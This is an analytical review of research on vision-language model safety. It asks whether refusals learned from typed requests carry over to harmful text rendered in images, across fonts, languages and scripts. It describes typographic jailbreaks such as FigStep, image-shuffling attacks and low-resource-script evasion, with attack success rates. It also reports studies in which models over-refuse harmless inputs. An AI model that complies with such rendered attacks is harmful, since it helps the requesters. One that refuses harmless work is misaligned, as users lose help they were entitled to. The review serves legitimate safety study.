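Safety datasets contain visual regularities. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) audited 1,558 requests from VLGuard. A simple classifier using only coarse colour statistics separated safe images from unsafe ones with an AUROC of 0.989. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random unsafe image above a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.

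But 557 of the 999 images appeared with more than one request, and the identity of the image predicted whether the request was harmful with an AUROC of only 0.721. A model often needs the typed words to tell VLGuard's harmful requests from its harmless ones, which may be why Chen and colleagues found such strong wording cues. The audit did not examine lettering or test whether models trained on VLGuard use the colour cue.

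The appearance of rendered text probably reaches the language model, since different fonts produce different visual tokens, but it is much less certain that training makes a model rely on it. Li and colleagues found visual safety neurons that had little consistent effect on new images, which suggests that models can learn features specific to one collection of images.

*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) provides evidence against the idea that models absorb any regularity in how their safety data looks. The experimenters trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B twelve times on questions about pictures of threatening scenes, using 50 pictures in a single visual style each time. All twelve models had attack success rates between 11.2% and 13.7% on FigStep, so the style of the training pictures made almost no difference. The experiment did not test fonts directly, because the training varied the style of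 scenes rather than lettering, and FigStep has only one style of text.

### Recognising intent without refusing

Even if a model doesn't memorise a particular font, its refusals could be more fragile than its reading. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Why does weak-OOD help?*, attribute this to safety training covering far fewer kinds of image than general training. "OOD" stands for out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. After a mild change to an image, the model should still largely understand the request but be less likely to refuse it. A severe change should impair both understanding and refusal, so harmful answers should first become more common and then less common as the changes become more severe.

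If the model answers every request that it reads and does not refuse, this account can be written as:

ASR = P(read) × (1 − P(refuse | read))

A mild change to the image reduces the model's chance of refusing a request it has read more than it reduces the chance of reading the request, so the attack success rate rises. Zhou and colleagues tested three kinds of image change on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Doubao-1.6, and found that the attack success rate rose and then fell as the changes became stronger.

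To separate the two factors, they cut images into blocks and rearranged the blocks. The images came from MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful questions with related pictures. They measured how often GPT-4o-mini refused these inputs and, separately, how often it labelled them harmful when asked. They also compared key phrases the model extracted from the images with reference phrases.

| GPT-4o-mini | Unchanged | 4 blocks | 9 blocks | 16 blocks | 25 blocks |
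|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 84.1% | 73.5% | 68.0% | 65.5% | 63.1% |
| Labelled harmful | 38.8% | 37.6% | 37.9% | 35.9% | 34.0% |
| Similarity of key phrases | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.238 | 0.224 | 0.215 |

With four blocks, refusals fell by almost 11 percentage points, while the other two measures barely changed. That fits the account, but the harm labels are a weak measure of what the model recognised. GPT-4o-mini refused more than twice as many unchanged inputs as it labelled harmful, so something other than this explicit judgement must have triggered many of the refusals. The harm labels also started so low that they had less room to fall. In relative terms, refusals fell by 25% between the unchanged images and 25 blocks, and harm labels fell by 12%.

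Zhou and colleagues also measured the internal activity of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 100 requests that it had initially refused. As the number of blocks increased, a signal associated with refusal fell sharply, while a signal meant to track intent fell gradually. Using only refused requests biases this comparison, because their refusal signals were probably already high. The paper's theory section also places harmful intent at the end of the full input and refusal at the end of the user's instruction, but its measurements use the reverse.

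*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) provides some better-controlled evidence that a model can recognise unsafe content without judging it unsafe. It used pairs of images that differed only in one small region. Models that wrongly judged the unsafe image to be safe could still answer a yes-or-no question about the detail that made it unsafe. In 32 of 59 such cases, strengthening the model's attention to the relevant visual tokens corrected the judgement. These were pictures rather than rendered text, but the failure resembles the one Zhou and colleagues propose.

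### Predictions for an unseen style

A style-held-out test trains refusals on some rendering styles and tests them on others. A simple model shows what surface cues would do in such a test. Let h be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and let c be 1 if the text has the look of the refusal examples and 0 if it does not. Suppose that a model refuses when

a·h + b·c > t

where a is the weight on meaning, b is the weight on look and t is the threshold. If every harmful training example has the trained look and no harmless one does, then training requires only that a + b exceed t and that t not be negative. It does not settle how the total divides between meaning and look. The table sets t to 1 and assumes that the model reads every request.

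| Invented weights | Harmful, trained style | Harmful, new style | Harmless, trained style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning only: a = 1.5, b = 0 | Refuses | Refuses | Answers |
| Look only: a = 0, b = 1.5 | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| Both needed: a = b = 0.75 | Refuses | Answers | Answers |
| Either enough: a = b = 1.5 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

All four models would score perfectly on a test that resembled the training set. If refusal depends only on how the text looks, the model should refuse fewer harmful requests in a new style, even when it reads them correctly, and should over-refuse harmless text in the trained style. These failures can also occur separately. A model that refuses only when text has both the trained style and harmful content will miss harmful requests in new styles but won't over-refuse. If either one is enough to trigger refusal, the model will over-refuse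 harmless text in the trained style but still refuse harmful requests in new styles.

*Attention Misses Visual Risk* (2025) describes a comparison that would suit the harmless half of the test. It keeps the typed instruction the same and changes only the text in the image, from a harmful activity to a harmless one such as making pizza dough. Repeating this comparison in trained and new fonts would separate the effect of the text's meaning from the effect of its appearance.

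There are already signs of the over-refusal that this view predicts. Yousaf and colleagues found that after training on VLGuard, a model refused nearly all harmless inputs that contained something alarming. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) reports that a Claude Sonnet model refused 69.44% of safe inputs in a multimodal test. The paper's explanation is that over-refusal is worst for formats, such as ciphers, that are probably more common in safety training than in general training. This fits the surface-cue view, but the researchers were guessing about training data they had not seen.

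### Whether more varied data removes the cues

One objection is that these failures come from small, uniform datasets. If harmful and harmless requests both came in many wordings and styles, no single cue would predict refusal, so a model would have to use the request's meaning. Developers already vary their data this way. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes using a language model to rewrite training content in new forms with the same meaning, and removing apologies from refusals because they had become a common artefact of safety data.

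Some results support the reply. Wang and colleagues got better results on disguised requests, especially past-tense and persuasive ones, when they trained on 5,000 harmful examples instead of 800. In *SafeVid* (2025), training a video model on 350,000 safety examples raised its safety score on MM-SafetyBench images with rendered text from 42.02% to 74.31%. Training on video therefore helped with text in still images, although the score does not separate refusals from other safe responses.

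For VLMs, the best evidence on the amount of data comes from *ContraSafe-VL* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on 20,000 safety examples, then added preference training on between 1,000 and about 53,000 examples. As the preference set grew, the average safety score rose from 87.9% to 96.9%, with most of the gain by 20,000 examples. Over-refusal rose from 4.1% with the smallest set to 8.9% at 20,000 examples, then fell to 6.3% with the full set.

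The dataset also includes 10,115 pairs in which the typed question stays the same and a change to the image makes it harmful or harmless. The researchers edited some images to make them safe and others to make them unsafe, so that traces of editing would not become a cue. Leaving out the pairs, along with the part of the training objective that used them, worsened the balance between safety and over-refusal. Because the edits changed what the images depicted, this result does not show whether the same approach would work for lettering.

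The kind of variety in the training examples seems to matter more than their number. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part of each harmful training request and kept the rest of the wording. A text-only Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of the resulting harmless requests before safety training and 71.4% afterwards, even though the training mix included other harmless examples.

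Xue and colleagues then compared about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 that matched the wording of the harmful ones. The model refused 95.8% of ordinary maths problems with the general examples and 1.0% with the matched ones. However, the attack success rate on one harmful benchmark was higher with the matched set, at 8.0% compared with 1.4%. They identified refusals by stock phrases, but this scoring method is unlikely to explain differences this large.

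Other text-only studies suggest adding data is not enough. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that models trained on refusal statements over-refused more than models trained only on the reasons for refusing, and that increasing the safety set from 256 to 2,048 examples did not change this. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) found that training guard models, which monitor other models for misbehaviour, on more diverse data reliably improved detection of some unfamiliar failures, but did little for others or made detection worse. Later training can also introduce new cues. According to *When Style Breaks Safety* (2025), fine-tuning on prompts with superficial style patterns made models more vulnerable to harmful requests.

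Under the simple model above, training on harmful requests in many fonts would stop any one font from predicting refusal. But if the harmless examples contained little rendered text, the presence of writing in an image could become the new cue. A model trained that way might pass every test of harmful requests in unseen fonts and still refuse to read a shopping list. Adding harmless text in the same fonts to the training data would remove that cue.

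## The view that unfamiliar scripts look safe because they go unread

The previous two views concern how a model responds to text it has read from an image. A third view is that many reassuring results come from requests the model never read. A model that can't read a script will rarely give harmful answers to requests in it, whether or not it would refuse them if it could read them. If this view is right, improving a model's reading will reveal any gaps in its safety training.

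This view limits the evidence for the other two more than it competes with them, because a model's attack success rate (ASR) can't be much higher than the share of requests it reads. If the view is right, refusals should be about as rare as harmful answers where a model reads badly. As its reading improves, harmful answers should become more common, unless its refusals in that script improve too.

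### Harmful requests in twelve languages

The most direct evidence comes from *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026), which adapted the 1,680 harmful questions of MM-SafetyBench to 12 languages in seven writing systems. Language models produced candidate translations, and native or proficient speakers chose the final versions. The researchers also checked the rendered text by hand for broken letters and wrong reading direction, which are particular risks in Arabic and Urdu.

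In the typed test, each model received the harmful question with a plain black image. In the rendered test, the harmful words appeared only in the image, alongside a harmless typed prompt to follow or describe what was written there. GPT-4.1 Nano judged the responses.

Two of the three models, PALO and PARROT, acquired most of their multilingual ability late, through fine-tuning on instructions in several languages. When the image text was in English, PALO gave harmful answers up to 35% of the time and PARROT up to 39%. For Bengali, Hindi and Urdu text, PALO's rate fell to between 0% and 4%. It also refused almost no non-English text, so it must have neither answered nor refused the great majority of requests in those three languages. Instead, it described scenes that weren't in the image or produced incoherent text. Malik and colleagues call this safety-by-failure, which seems right for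 PALO.

In a separate experiment, the researchers optimised images to provoke harmful output, and PALO produced it at substantial rates in Bengali and Urdu. So its low rates in the ordinary test were not due to firm refusal or a general inability to write harmful text in those languages.

The lettering may not have been the main obstacle. PALO behaved similarly when the requests were typed and the image contained no text. It gave harmful answers to only 6% of typed Bengali requests and 4% of typed Urdu ones, again with few refusals. The rates for PALO and PARROT in English, Spanish, French and Chinese were 24% to 33%. Poor understanding of the language would explain this difference.

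Malik and colleagues also tested typed prompts in English while keeping the image text in the other language. Harmful answers became more common in several languages. If the model had recovered nothing from the image, switching the prompt to English should not have had this effect, so the typed prompt caused part of the failure in those languages. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the failures arise in the vision encoder, the projector or the language model.

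The reading failures were inferred from the models' responses, but a separate study, *Centurio* (Geigle, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), measured reading in the same two model families by asking models to name labels in synthetic charts. PALO's 7-billion-parameter version got 22.4% right in English and 2.7% across ten other languages, which fits the safety result.

PARROT named none of the chart labels, even in English, yet it gave harmful answers to as many as 39% of rendered English requests. Chart labels may be harder to read than the lettering in MM-SafetyBench, or PARROT may have failed to answer in the form the chart test required. Some of its "harmful" answers may also have been guesses that the judge scored too severely. In any of these cases, the chart scores are better for ranking languages than for estimating P(read) in the safety test.

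### What Qwen3-VL did with the other requests

The third model, Qwen3-VL, was trained on multilingual data at several stages. Depending on the languages, it gave harmful answers to 5% to 16% of rendered requests and refused 4% to 21%. The rate of harmful answers did not collapse in non-English scripts. Malik and colleagues conclude that the model reads and understands the harmful text before refusing, which they call genuine cross-lingual safety.

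The refusals do suggest that Qwen3-VL recognised some harmful requests in several scripts. But even if both rates were at the top of their ranges, harmful answers and refusals would account for only 37% of responses. At least 63% were therefore neither, and the share could be as high as 91%. Those responses could include several things:

- **Reading failures.** Malik and colleagues told the judge to mark repetitive or meaningless text as safe, so a "safe" label does not show that the model understood the request.
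- **Descriptions of the image.** The typed prompt allowed the model to describe the written instruction, and a model could do that without carrying it out.
- **Acceptable answers.** The benchmark includes medical questions, for example, to which a model can give harmless general information.
- **Warnings or redirections** that stop short of a refusal.

The first of these would support the third view, while the last two could be good behaviour. Excluding the remainder doesn't resolve the question either, because refusals could then make up anywhere from 20% (4 refusals to 16 harmful answers) to 81% (21 to 5) of the clear refusals and harmful answers, given the two ranges. These figures don't establish "genuine safety", although the model does seem to read more scripts than PALO.

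Refusal rates also depend heavily on the requests and scoring rules. Qwen3-VL-8B refused 95.1% of requests on VISAFE-EVAL and at most 21% on MM-SafetyBench. These rates are compatible because VISAFE-EVAL kept only requests that most models refuse when typed. Neither rate measures how often the model refuses rendered text in general.

Qwen3-VL's results on typed requests are more informative about gaps in safety training. It gave harmful answers to 3% of requests in English, its lowest rate, compared with 13% in Hindi and 16% in Bengali, where PALO had looked especially safe. The third view predicts this pattern when a model understands a language better than its safety training covers it. However, Qwen3-VL and PALO are quite different models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of better understanding.

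### Languages that models can read but refuse less often

*Beyond Words* (Derner and Batistič, 2025) tested seven languages written in the Latin alphabet and found more harmful answers in the less widely used ones, the opposite of PALO's pattern. Derner and Batistič translated requests from AttaQ, a set of 1,402 harmful English prompts, into six other languages. They used three samples of 140 prompts and presented each prompt both as typed text and as an image with no accompanying text. Every image used plain black sans-serif type on a single line, so the style stayed constant across languages. GPT-4o labelled each response separately for harm and for refusal.

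The table gives average rates, with typed requests before the arrow and rendered requests after it.

| Language | GPT-4.1 mini: harmful | GPT-4.1 mini: refused | Llama 4 Scout: harmful | Llama 4 Scout: refused | Qwen2-VL-72B: harmful | Qwen2-VL-72B: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% → 5% | 87% → 81% | 11% → 4% | 74% → 84% | 2% → 3% | 87% → 86% |
| Spanish | 1% → 10% | 84% → 73% | 2% → 4% | 85% → 79% | 1% → 2% | 90% → 88% |
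| French | 1% → 13% | 80% → 68% | 4% → 8% | 82% → 76% | 1% → 4% | 87% → 82% |
| German | 2% → 19% | 79% → 61% | 5% → 5% | 79% → 82% | 4% → 7% | 84% → 80% |
| Czech | 1% → 15% | 81% → 67% | 4% → 19% | 80% → 61% | 2% → 22% | 86% → 62% |
| Slovenian | 2% → 21% | 79% → 54% | 5% → 22% | 73% → 53% | 9% → 29% | 75% → 52% |
| Valencian | 1% → 32% | 83% → 51% | 3% → 6% | 85% → 77% | 5% → 16% | 82% → 70% |

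A failure to read the text can't explain the largest changes. When GPT-4.1 mini received Valencian requests as images, its refusals fell by 32 percentage points and its harmful answers rose by 31. The share of responses that were neither refusals nor harmful answers rose only from about 16% to 17%. Nearly all the lost refusals appear to have become harmful answers, so the model must have read much of the text.

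This can be true alongside the PALO result because language coverage affects reading and refusal separately. If a model reads a language well but its safety training included little of that language, it will answer many harmful requests. If it can't read the script, it won't understand the requests. Moving from English to less familiar languages could therefore make harmful answers more common at first, then rarer once the model can no longer read the text. A test that included only English and scripts the model couldn't read would miss the languages in between, where harmful answers could be most common.

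Thin coverage of the language doesn't fully explain the failures, though. GPT-4.1 mini refused 83% of requests typed in Valencian and 81% of English requests rendered as images, close to the 87% it refused in typed English. But it refused only 51% of Valencian requests rendered as images. If the language and the image had separate effects, the expected rate would be about 77%. An unfamiliar language and an image may each slightly weaken an internal refusal signal, with only the two together pushing many requests below the threshold for refusing.

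The missing instruction may also matter more in some languages than in others. A model given only a picture of Slovenian text might translate it, which would lower the refusal rate, and the judge might sometimes count the translation as harmful. Derner and Batistič checked some of the judge's labels by hand and found them accurate overall, so this probably isn't the main cause. Poor machine translation probably doesn't explain the gap either, because the typed and rendered requests used the same translations.

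The pattern also varies by model. Llama 4 Scout refused English and German requests more often when they were rendered, and rendering affected it much less in Valencian than in Czech or Slovenian. Rendered attacks on GPT-4.1 mini succeeded more often in German than in Czech, although German is more widely used. How widely a language is used is evidently a poor guide to how well a particular model's refusal training covers it.

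### Harm in the image and harm in the text

If poorer reading makes a model look safer and weaker refusal makes it look less safe, the effect of changing language should depend on whether the model has to get the harmful content from the image. Shi, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lingua-SafetyBench* with 100,440 harmful image–text pairs in ten languages. In roughly half the pairs, the harm was mainly in the image, and the researchers translated both the typed query and any writing in the image. A third of these images showed only text, a third only a picture, and a third both. In the other half of the pairs, the harm was in the typed request and the image was harmless.

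They compared English and Chinese, which they classed as high-resource languages, with the other eight.

| Attack success rate | Harm mainly in image: English, Chinese | Harm mainly in image: other eight | Harm mainly in text: English, Chinese | Harm mainly in text: other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven model families | 34.4% | 31.7% | 44.1% | 47.9% |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.6% | 35.9% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
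| Qwen2.5-VL | 37.8% | 37.4% | 49.7% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 26.4% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3 | 24.7% | 22.6% | 14.7% | 28.1% |

On average, models looked slightly safer in the other eight languages when the harm was in the image and less safe when it was in the text. The same pattern appeared when a different judging model rescored the responses. Attacks on Qwen2-VL-7B succeeded more often in Arabic than in English when the harm was mainly in the text (68.7% versus 60.5%), but less often when it was mainly in the image (29.3% versus 44.4%). In one example with an image about malware, a model understood the English version and gave a harmful answer, but misinterpreted the Arabic version and gave a harmless one.

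That supports the third view, but the benchmark only roughly tests whether a model can read the text. Shi, Shao and colleagues did not report refusal rates for the harmful requests, so their explanation rests on ASR and selected examples. The figures for harm in images also include pictures with no writing. If unreadable scripts were the main cause, languages in the Latin alphabet should have had higher ASRs than those in other scripts, but in Qwen2-VL-7B they often didn't. When the harm was mainly in the image, the model's ASR was 40.0% in Japanese, 36.1% in Finnish, 36.0% in Norwegian and 34.0% in Spanish.

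Some low attack success rates may have more to do with how well models follow instructions than with how well they read. Norwegian and English had the two lowest overall rates in the study. The researchers suspect that English benefits from more safety training, while models are worse at doing what a Norwegian prompt asks. They did not test this explanation, but if it is right, Norwegian prompts look safe because models fail to carry them out, even though the models know the alphabet well.

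The three generations of Qwen models offer a rough test of whether improvement exposes hidden risk. As the view predicts, the apparent safety advantage of the other eight languages disappeared. For harm in images, their attack success rate was 7.7 points below that of English and Chinese in the first generation, 0.4 points below in Qwen2.5-VL, and 3.5 points above in Qwen3-VL.

However, their ASR rose from 35.9% to 37.4% and then fell to 29.8%. Refusals or other safe responses probably improved along with reading, but more so in English and Chinese. The gap for harm in text also widened, from 2.5 points to 11.9, which better reading of images can't explain. The strong form of the prediction, that better reading makes a model more harmful overall, fails here because developers also changed the safety training.

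Gemini 3 follows the original pattern for harm in images, but by only two points. The figures for this and the other large models are consistent with about 300 English and Chinese requests of each kind, and in a sample that small, a two-point difference could easily be chance. Gemini 3's gap for harm in text is much larger and less likely to be chance.

### Separating the script from the language

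Changing from English to Hindi changes both the language and the script, so a drop in harmful answers could come from either. Training experiments by Geigle and colleagues help separate the two, although they concern reading rather than refusal. The researchers built small VLMs from a vision encoder and the 3.8-billion-parameter language model Phi 3.5, then trained them on machine-translated data in 100 languages. One model nearly always captioned images in the requested language, except in the least-resourced group of languages, but it named only 0.1% of chart labels in non-Latin scripts.

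Translated training data can leave this gap because translation changes the typed text but leaves any writing in the image in English. A model can then learn to converse in Hindi without learning to read it in an image. To address this, Geigle and colleagues added 500,000 synthetic images of text to the first stage of training and 50,000 to the second, in varying mixtures of languages. They also trained the vision encoder in these runs.

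| Synthetic text images in training | English labels read | Other Latin-script languages | Other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 23.1% | 0.2% |
| All in English | 55.8% | 39.9% | 3.9% |
| Half in English | 53.8% | 41.8% | 7.1% |
| 1% in English | 54.8% | 43.5% | 8.0% |
| Half in English, extra non-Latin | 54.6% | 41.0% | 9.9% |

In these models, reading depended more on the script than on how much data the language had. Zulu has far less data than Chinese but uses the Latin alphabet. With extra non-Latin images in training, the model read 36.8% of Zulu labels and 0.6% of Chinese ones. English images also improved reading in Zulu, because the letters are largely the same.

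The training also helped some scripts much more than others. With the same mixture, the model read 25.6% of labels in Russian and 20.2% in Arabic, but only 7.0% in Hindi and less than 4% in Korean and Thai. Geigle and colleagues suggest that other scripts may need orders of magnitude more training images. Larger training efforts do seem to work, since Qwen2-VL-7B read 64.9% of labels across the ten languages other than English. When the encoder was kept fixed, the mixture with half its images in English raised the share of labels read in other scripts to only 3.5%, so the encoder accounts for some of the problem.

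These results make it plausible that PALO understood some typed Hindi but couldn't read it in images. They don't show whether refusals learned from typed Hindi would apply to the images once the model could read them.

Punjabi allows a closer comparison because people write it in three scripts. Gurmukhi is the usual script in India, Shahmukhi is a form of the Perso-Arabic script used in Pakistan, and Roman Punjabi uses Latin letters. In *Not Truly Multilingual*, Singh, Pawar and colleagues (2026) gave ten VLMs the same 375 multiple-choice questions about images, typed in each script. The gap between a model's best and worst script ranged from about 4 points for Qwen2-VL-72B to 16 points for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. Script alone can therefore affect how well a model understands even a typed request.

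Eight of the ten models did best on Punjabi written in Gurmukhi. GPT-4o scored 90.9% in Gurmukhi and about 87% in both Roman and Shahmukhi. Models handle the Roman alphabet extremely well, but their training data probably contains less Punjabi written in it. Safety tests for unfamiliar scripts should therefore include unfamiliar ways of writing a language in a familiar alphabet.

Singh and colleagues also report that GPT-4o answered only 78.1% of the questions correctly in all three scripts. That figure exaggerates the effect of script, because a model whose answers vary between runs would also score lower if it had to answer each question correctly three times. Asking each question three times in one script would provide a baseline.

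*Beyond 'One Language, One Script'* (Singh, Pawar and Reddiboina, 2026), a shorter version of the work, includes a test with Punjabi text inside the image that varied the image's script and the typed question's script independently. For images with Gurmukhi text, changing only the question's script moved accuracy by up to 55 points for Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and up to 50 for Qwen2-VL-7B. For images with Shahmukhi text, accuracy varied by 15 to 40 points for every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers attribute this to systematic failures in reading Perso-Arabic text.

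Their measure doesn't support that explanation very well. It records how much accuracy changes with the script of the question, and a model that couldn't read Shahmukhi images at all might score about equally badly whichever script the question used. The large gaps suggest that models have trouble connecting a question in one script with an image in another. Malik and colleagues may have seen a related effect when an English prompt led to more harmful answers about text in other languages.

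The Punjabi questions were harmless, so the results concern accuracy, not refusal. The same design could test refusal by presenting one set of harmful requests in all three scripts, both typed and rendered, and separately asking the model to transcribe each image. If a model transcribed the Shahmukhi and Gurmukhi versions equally well but refused the Shahmukhi ones less often, neither the language nor a failure to read the words could explain the difference.

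## Does training on one form of text protect another?

The first two views predict different results from safety training. If refusal depends on meaning, training on typed requests should also protect against rendered requests that the model can read. If refusal depends on surface cues, the protection should carry over only when both forms share those cues. Two studies from 2024 seem to support opposite answers, although both trained LLaVA-1.5-7B.

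### Two results from 2024

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, introduced VLGuard, which they describe as the first public safety dataset for VLMs. Its training set has 2,000 images and about 3,000 pairs of instructions and responses. There are 900 personal photographs and 300 images of objects such as weapons and cigarettes. The other 800 images are memes and deceptive advertisements, which usually contain writing. A version of GPT-4 that accepts images wrote the instructions and responses. Each harmful image came with one instruction and a refusal, while each harmless image came with a harmless instruction and a harmful one.

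The researchers fine-tuned LLaVA on VLGuard and 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data. They also trained a version on the same ordinary examples, but with a text-only safety dataset instead of VLGuard.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B, attack success rate | No safety training | Text-only safety data | VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed harmful requests, no image | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The same, with a phrase urging compliance | 78.3% | 8.9% | 13.1% |
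| Typed harmful requests about harmless images | 87.5% | 85.1% | 0.9% |
| Harmful images | 72.6% | 56.6% | 0.2% |
| FigStep (rendered requests) | 90.4% | 87.0% | 0.0% |

Zong and colleagues conclude that text-only data is not enough for VLMs. But the third row suggests that the lettering was not the main obstacle. The harm in those requests is in the typed instruction, so the model had nothing to read in the image, and the text-trained version still answered 85.1% of them. Either the image prevented the refusals, or the text-only data did not cover requests like these, some of which were fairly mild, such as asking for personal details about people in a photograph.

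Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained only the language model inside LLaVA, left the vision encoder and projector alone, and used no images. Their method, textual unlearning, combines three terms:

loss = −0.5 × L(harmful answer) + L(refusal) + D(ordinary questions)

L is −log p for a given answer to a harmful question. Because the first term has a minus sign, training makes the harmful answer less likely. The second term makes a stock refusal more likely. D measures how far the model's output on ordinary questions has moved from the original model's.

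Three volunteers then rated responses without knowing which version of the model had produced them. Harmful answers to FigStep requests fell from 53.8% to 5.7%. On Jailbreak in Pieces, a set of attacks that hide harmful content in images, the rate fell from 92.0% to 7.7%. Each volunteer rated 252 responses across five versions of the model and three test sets, or about 17 per combination if the split was even, so the percentages are rough. Still, falls this large are unlikely to be chance.

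### Why the results differ

The choice of model can't explain the conflict, and differences in scoring probably explain only a little of it. Zong and colleagues counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, which can overstate harm. Their rate for the original model was 90.4%, compared with the volunteers' 53.8%. Some of the text-trained model's responses that they counted as successful attacks may therefore have been harmless. But if text-only training had taught the model to refuse many rendered requests, refusal phrases would have become more common and the rate would have fallen by more than 3 points.

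The difference in training objectives matters more for the three views. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to refuse when it recognises a certain kind of request, so it protects against a rendered request only if the model recognises that request as the same kind. Unlearning also makes the harmful answer less likely, and that answer is text whether the request was typed or rendered. Unlearning could therefore protect against rendered requests even if the model represented them quite differently from typed ones. In one example from Chakraborty and colleagues, the unlearned model began to comply with a harmful request, then declined in the same sentence.

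The low rates do not seem to come from a loss of reading ability. The researchers report that the unlearned model sometimes read out the harmful words in an image and then stopped without following them. Llama Guard, an automatic judge, wrongly counted one such response as harmful. The response wasn't a refusal either, so the fall in harmful answers may be larger than the rise in refusals.

Chakraborty and colleagues also report that unlearning works better than ordinary fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning they compared it with was weak. They fine-tuned one version of LLaVA to refuse the FigStep images, and the volunteers still found harmful answers to 30.8% of FigStep requests. Zong and colleagues did not train on FigStep, yet by their own count their fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 0% of its requests. Chakraborty and colleagues do not report results for ordinary fine-tuning on their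 text data, so their comparison does not separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

Ding, Li and colleagues (2025) made nearly this comparison in a later study, *Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models*. They used ordinary fine-tuning on text from SafeRLHF, which also supplied the harmful examples for textual unlearning. This cut the FigStep attack success rate on the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B from 50.0% to 3.6%. Text-only training can therefore protect LLaVA against rendered requests without unlearning, which makes the choice of training data a more likely explanation for the conflict.

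The ordinary examples that Zong and colleagues mixed with their text-only safety data may have been part of the problem. Every refusal in that training run came without an image, while the ordinary examples came from a dataset made up largely of images with questions and answers, so the presence of an image predicted that the model should answer. A model that learned this cue would refuse harmful typed requests but answer almost anything that came with an image, much as the table shows. Chakraborty and colleagues also used text for their ordinary examples, so their data contained no such cue. Neither group tested this explanation by changing only the mix of examples.

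### Text-only training on newer models

Ding and colleagues also trained two newer models, and the benefit of text-only data varied widely. They scored the FigStep responses with a newer version of Llama Guard.

| FigStep attack success rate | No added safety training | Text-only safety data | VLGuard | VLGuard with rewritten responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
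| Qwen2-VL-7B | (58.5%) | 18.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 38.8% | 30.6% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

The figure in brackets, which the paper gives as 58.53%, is probably a copying error. It is impossible with FigStep's 500 questions and matches the model's score on an unrelated test. The other figures show that text-only training removed nearly all harmful answers from LLaVA but only about a fifth of those from InternVL.

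These results are hard to explain with a simple version of either of the first two views. If models always refused according to meaning, InternVL should have benefited much more, since it evidently read at least the 30.6% of requests that it answered harmfully after training. If refusals learned from text never applied to images, LLaVA should not have improved. The models may differ in how closely their image tokens resemble text tokens. Yang and colleagues linked the gap between the two kinds of token to safety, and found that narrowing it before applying existing safety methods improved some of those methods by up to 18.2%. But Ding and colleagues did not measure this gap in the models they trained, so the explanation is untested for those models.

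### What VLGuard's 0% means

Training on VLGuard reduced FigStep's attack success rate to zero on every model in Ding and colleagues' study. FigStep's plain black lettering looks unlike the memes and advertisements in VLGuard, so refusal may have carried over to a new rendering style. At least one published VLGuard example contains an advertisement for a supposed cure for ringing in the ears, a typed instruction to follow the advice in the image, and a refusal. Training on examples like this could teach a model to treat words in an image as part of the request.

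FigStep can't distinguish this from a much cruder response, however. All 500 of its questions are harmful and share one layout and one accompanying typed prompt, so a model that refused whenever it saw that combination would also score 0%. Chen and colleagues' rewording brought back some harmful answers on FigStep, which suggests that refusal in VLGuard-trained models depends at least partly on cues.

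Zong and colleagues' other results add to the doubt. Their VLGuard-trained LLaVA answered 6.0% of the 200 harmful typed questions in XSTest but none of the rendered questions in FigStep. If the model refused rendered requests by reading them and then treating them like typed ones, it would be surprising if it refused them more reliably. However, the two tests use different questions, so this is only weak evidence.

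XSTest also measures over-refusal, with harmless questions such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program). The original LLaVA answered 91.2% of them. After training on VLGuard alone, it answered 41.6%. Adding the 5,000 ordinary examples raised this to 80.8%, and using ordinary examples without images raised it to 81.1%. The version that answered 80.8% is the one that scored 0% on FigStep. Its over-refusal is moderate, but these questions were typed and had no image, so they don't show how the model would treat a harmless page of text shown as an image.

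Ding and colleagues came closer to testing this by attaching a blank white image to harmless typed instructions. The image raised refusals from 17.6% to 42.2% in Qwen2-VL-7B trained on VLGuard, and from 38.0% to 48.7% in InternVL2.5-8B. FigStep's images are mostly white, so these models may be more likely to refuse them regardless of the text they contain. Ding and colleagues attribute the increase to VLGuard's refusals, most of which are simple rejections that open with "I'm sorry".

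To test this, they had a larger model rewrite the responses to unsafe requests so that each one explained the danger before giving a safe reply. The FigStep rates stayed below 1% (see the table above). With the rewritten responses, Qwen2-VL-7B responded appropriately to 91.2% of harmless instructions paired with suitable photographs, up from 64.4% with the original responses. LLaVA-1.5-13B rarely over-refused on this test even with the original responses, responding appropriately 95.3% of the time. A model clearly does not need a general habit of refusing images to reach 0% on FigStep, although a narrower habit of refusing pages of text could still explain that result.

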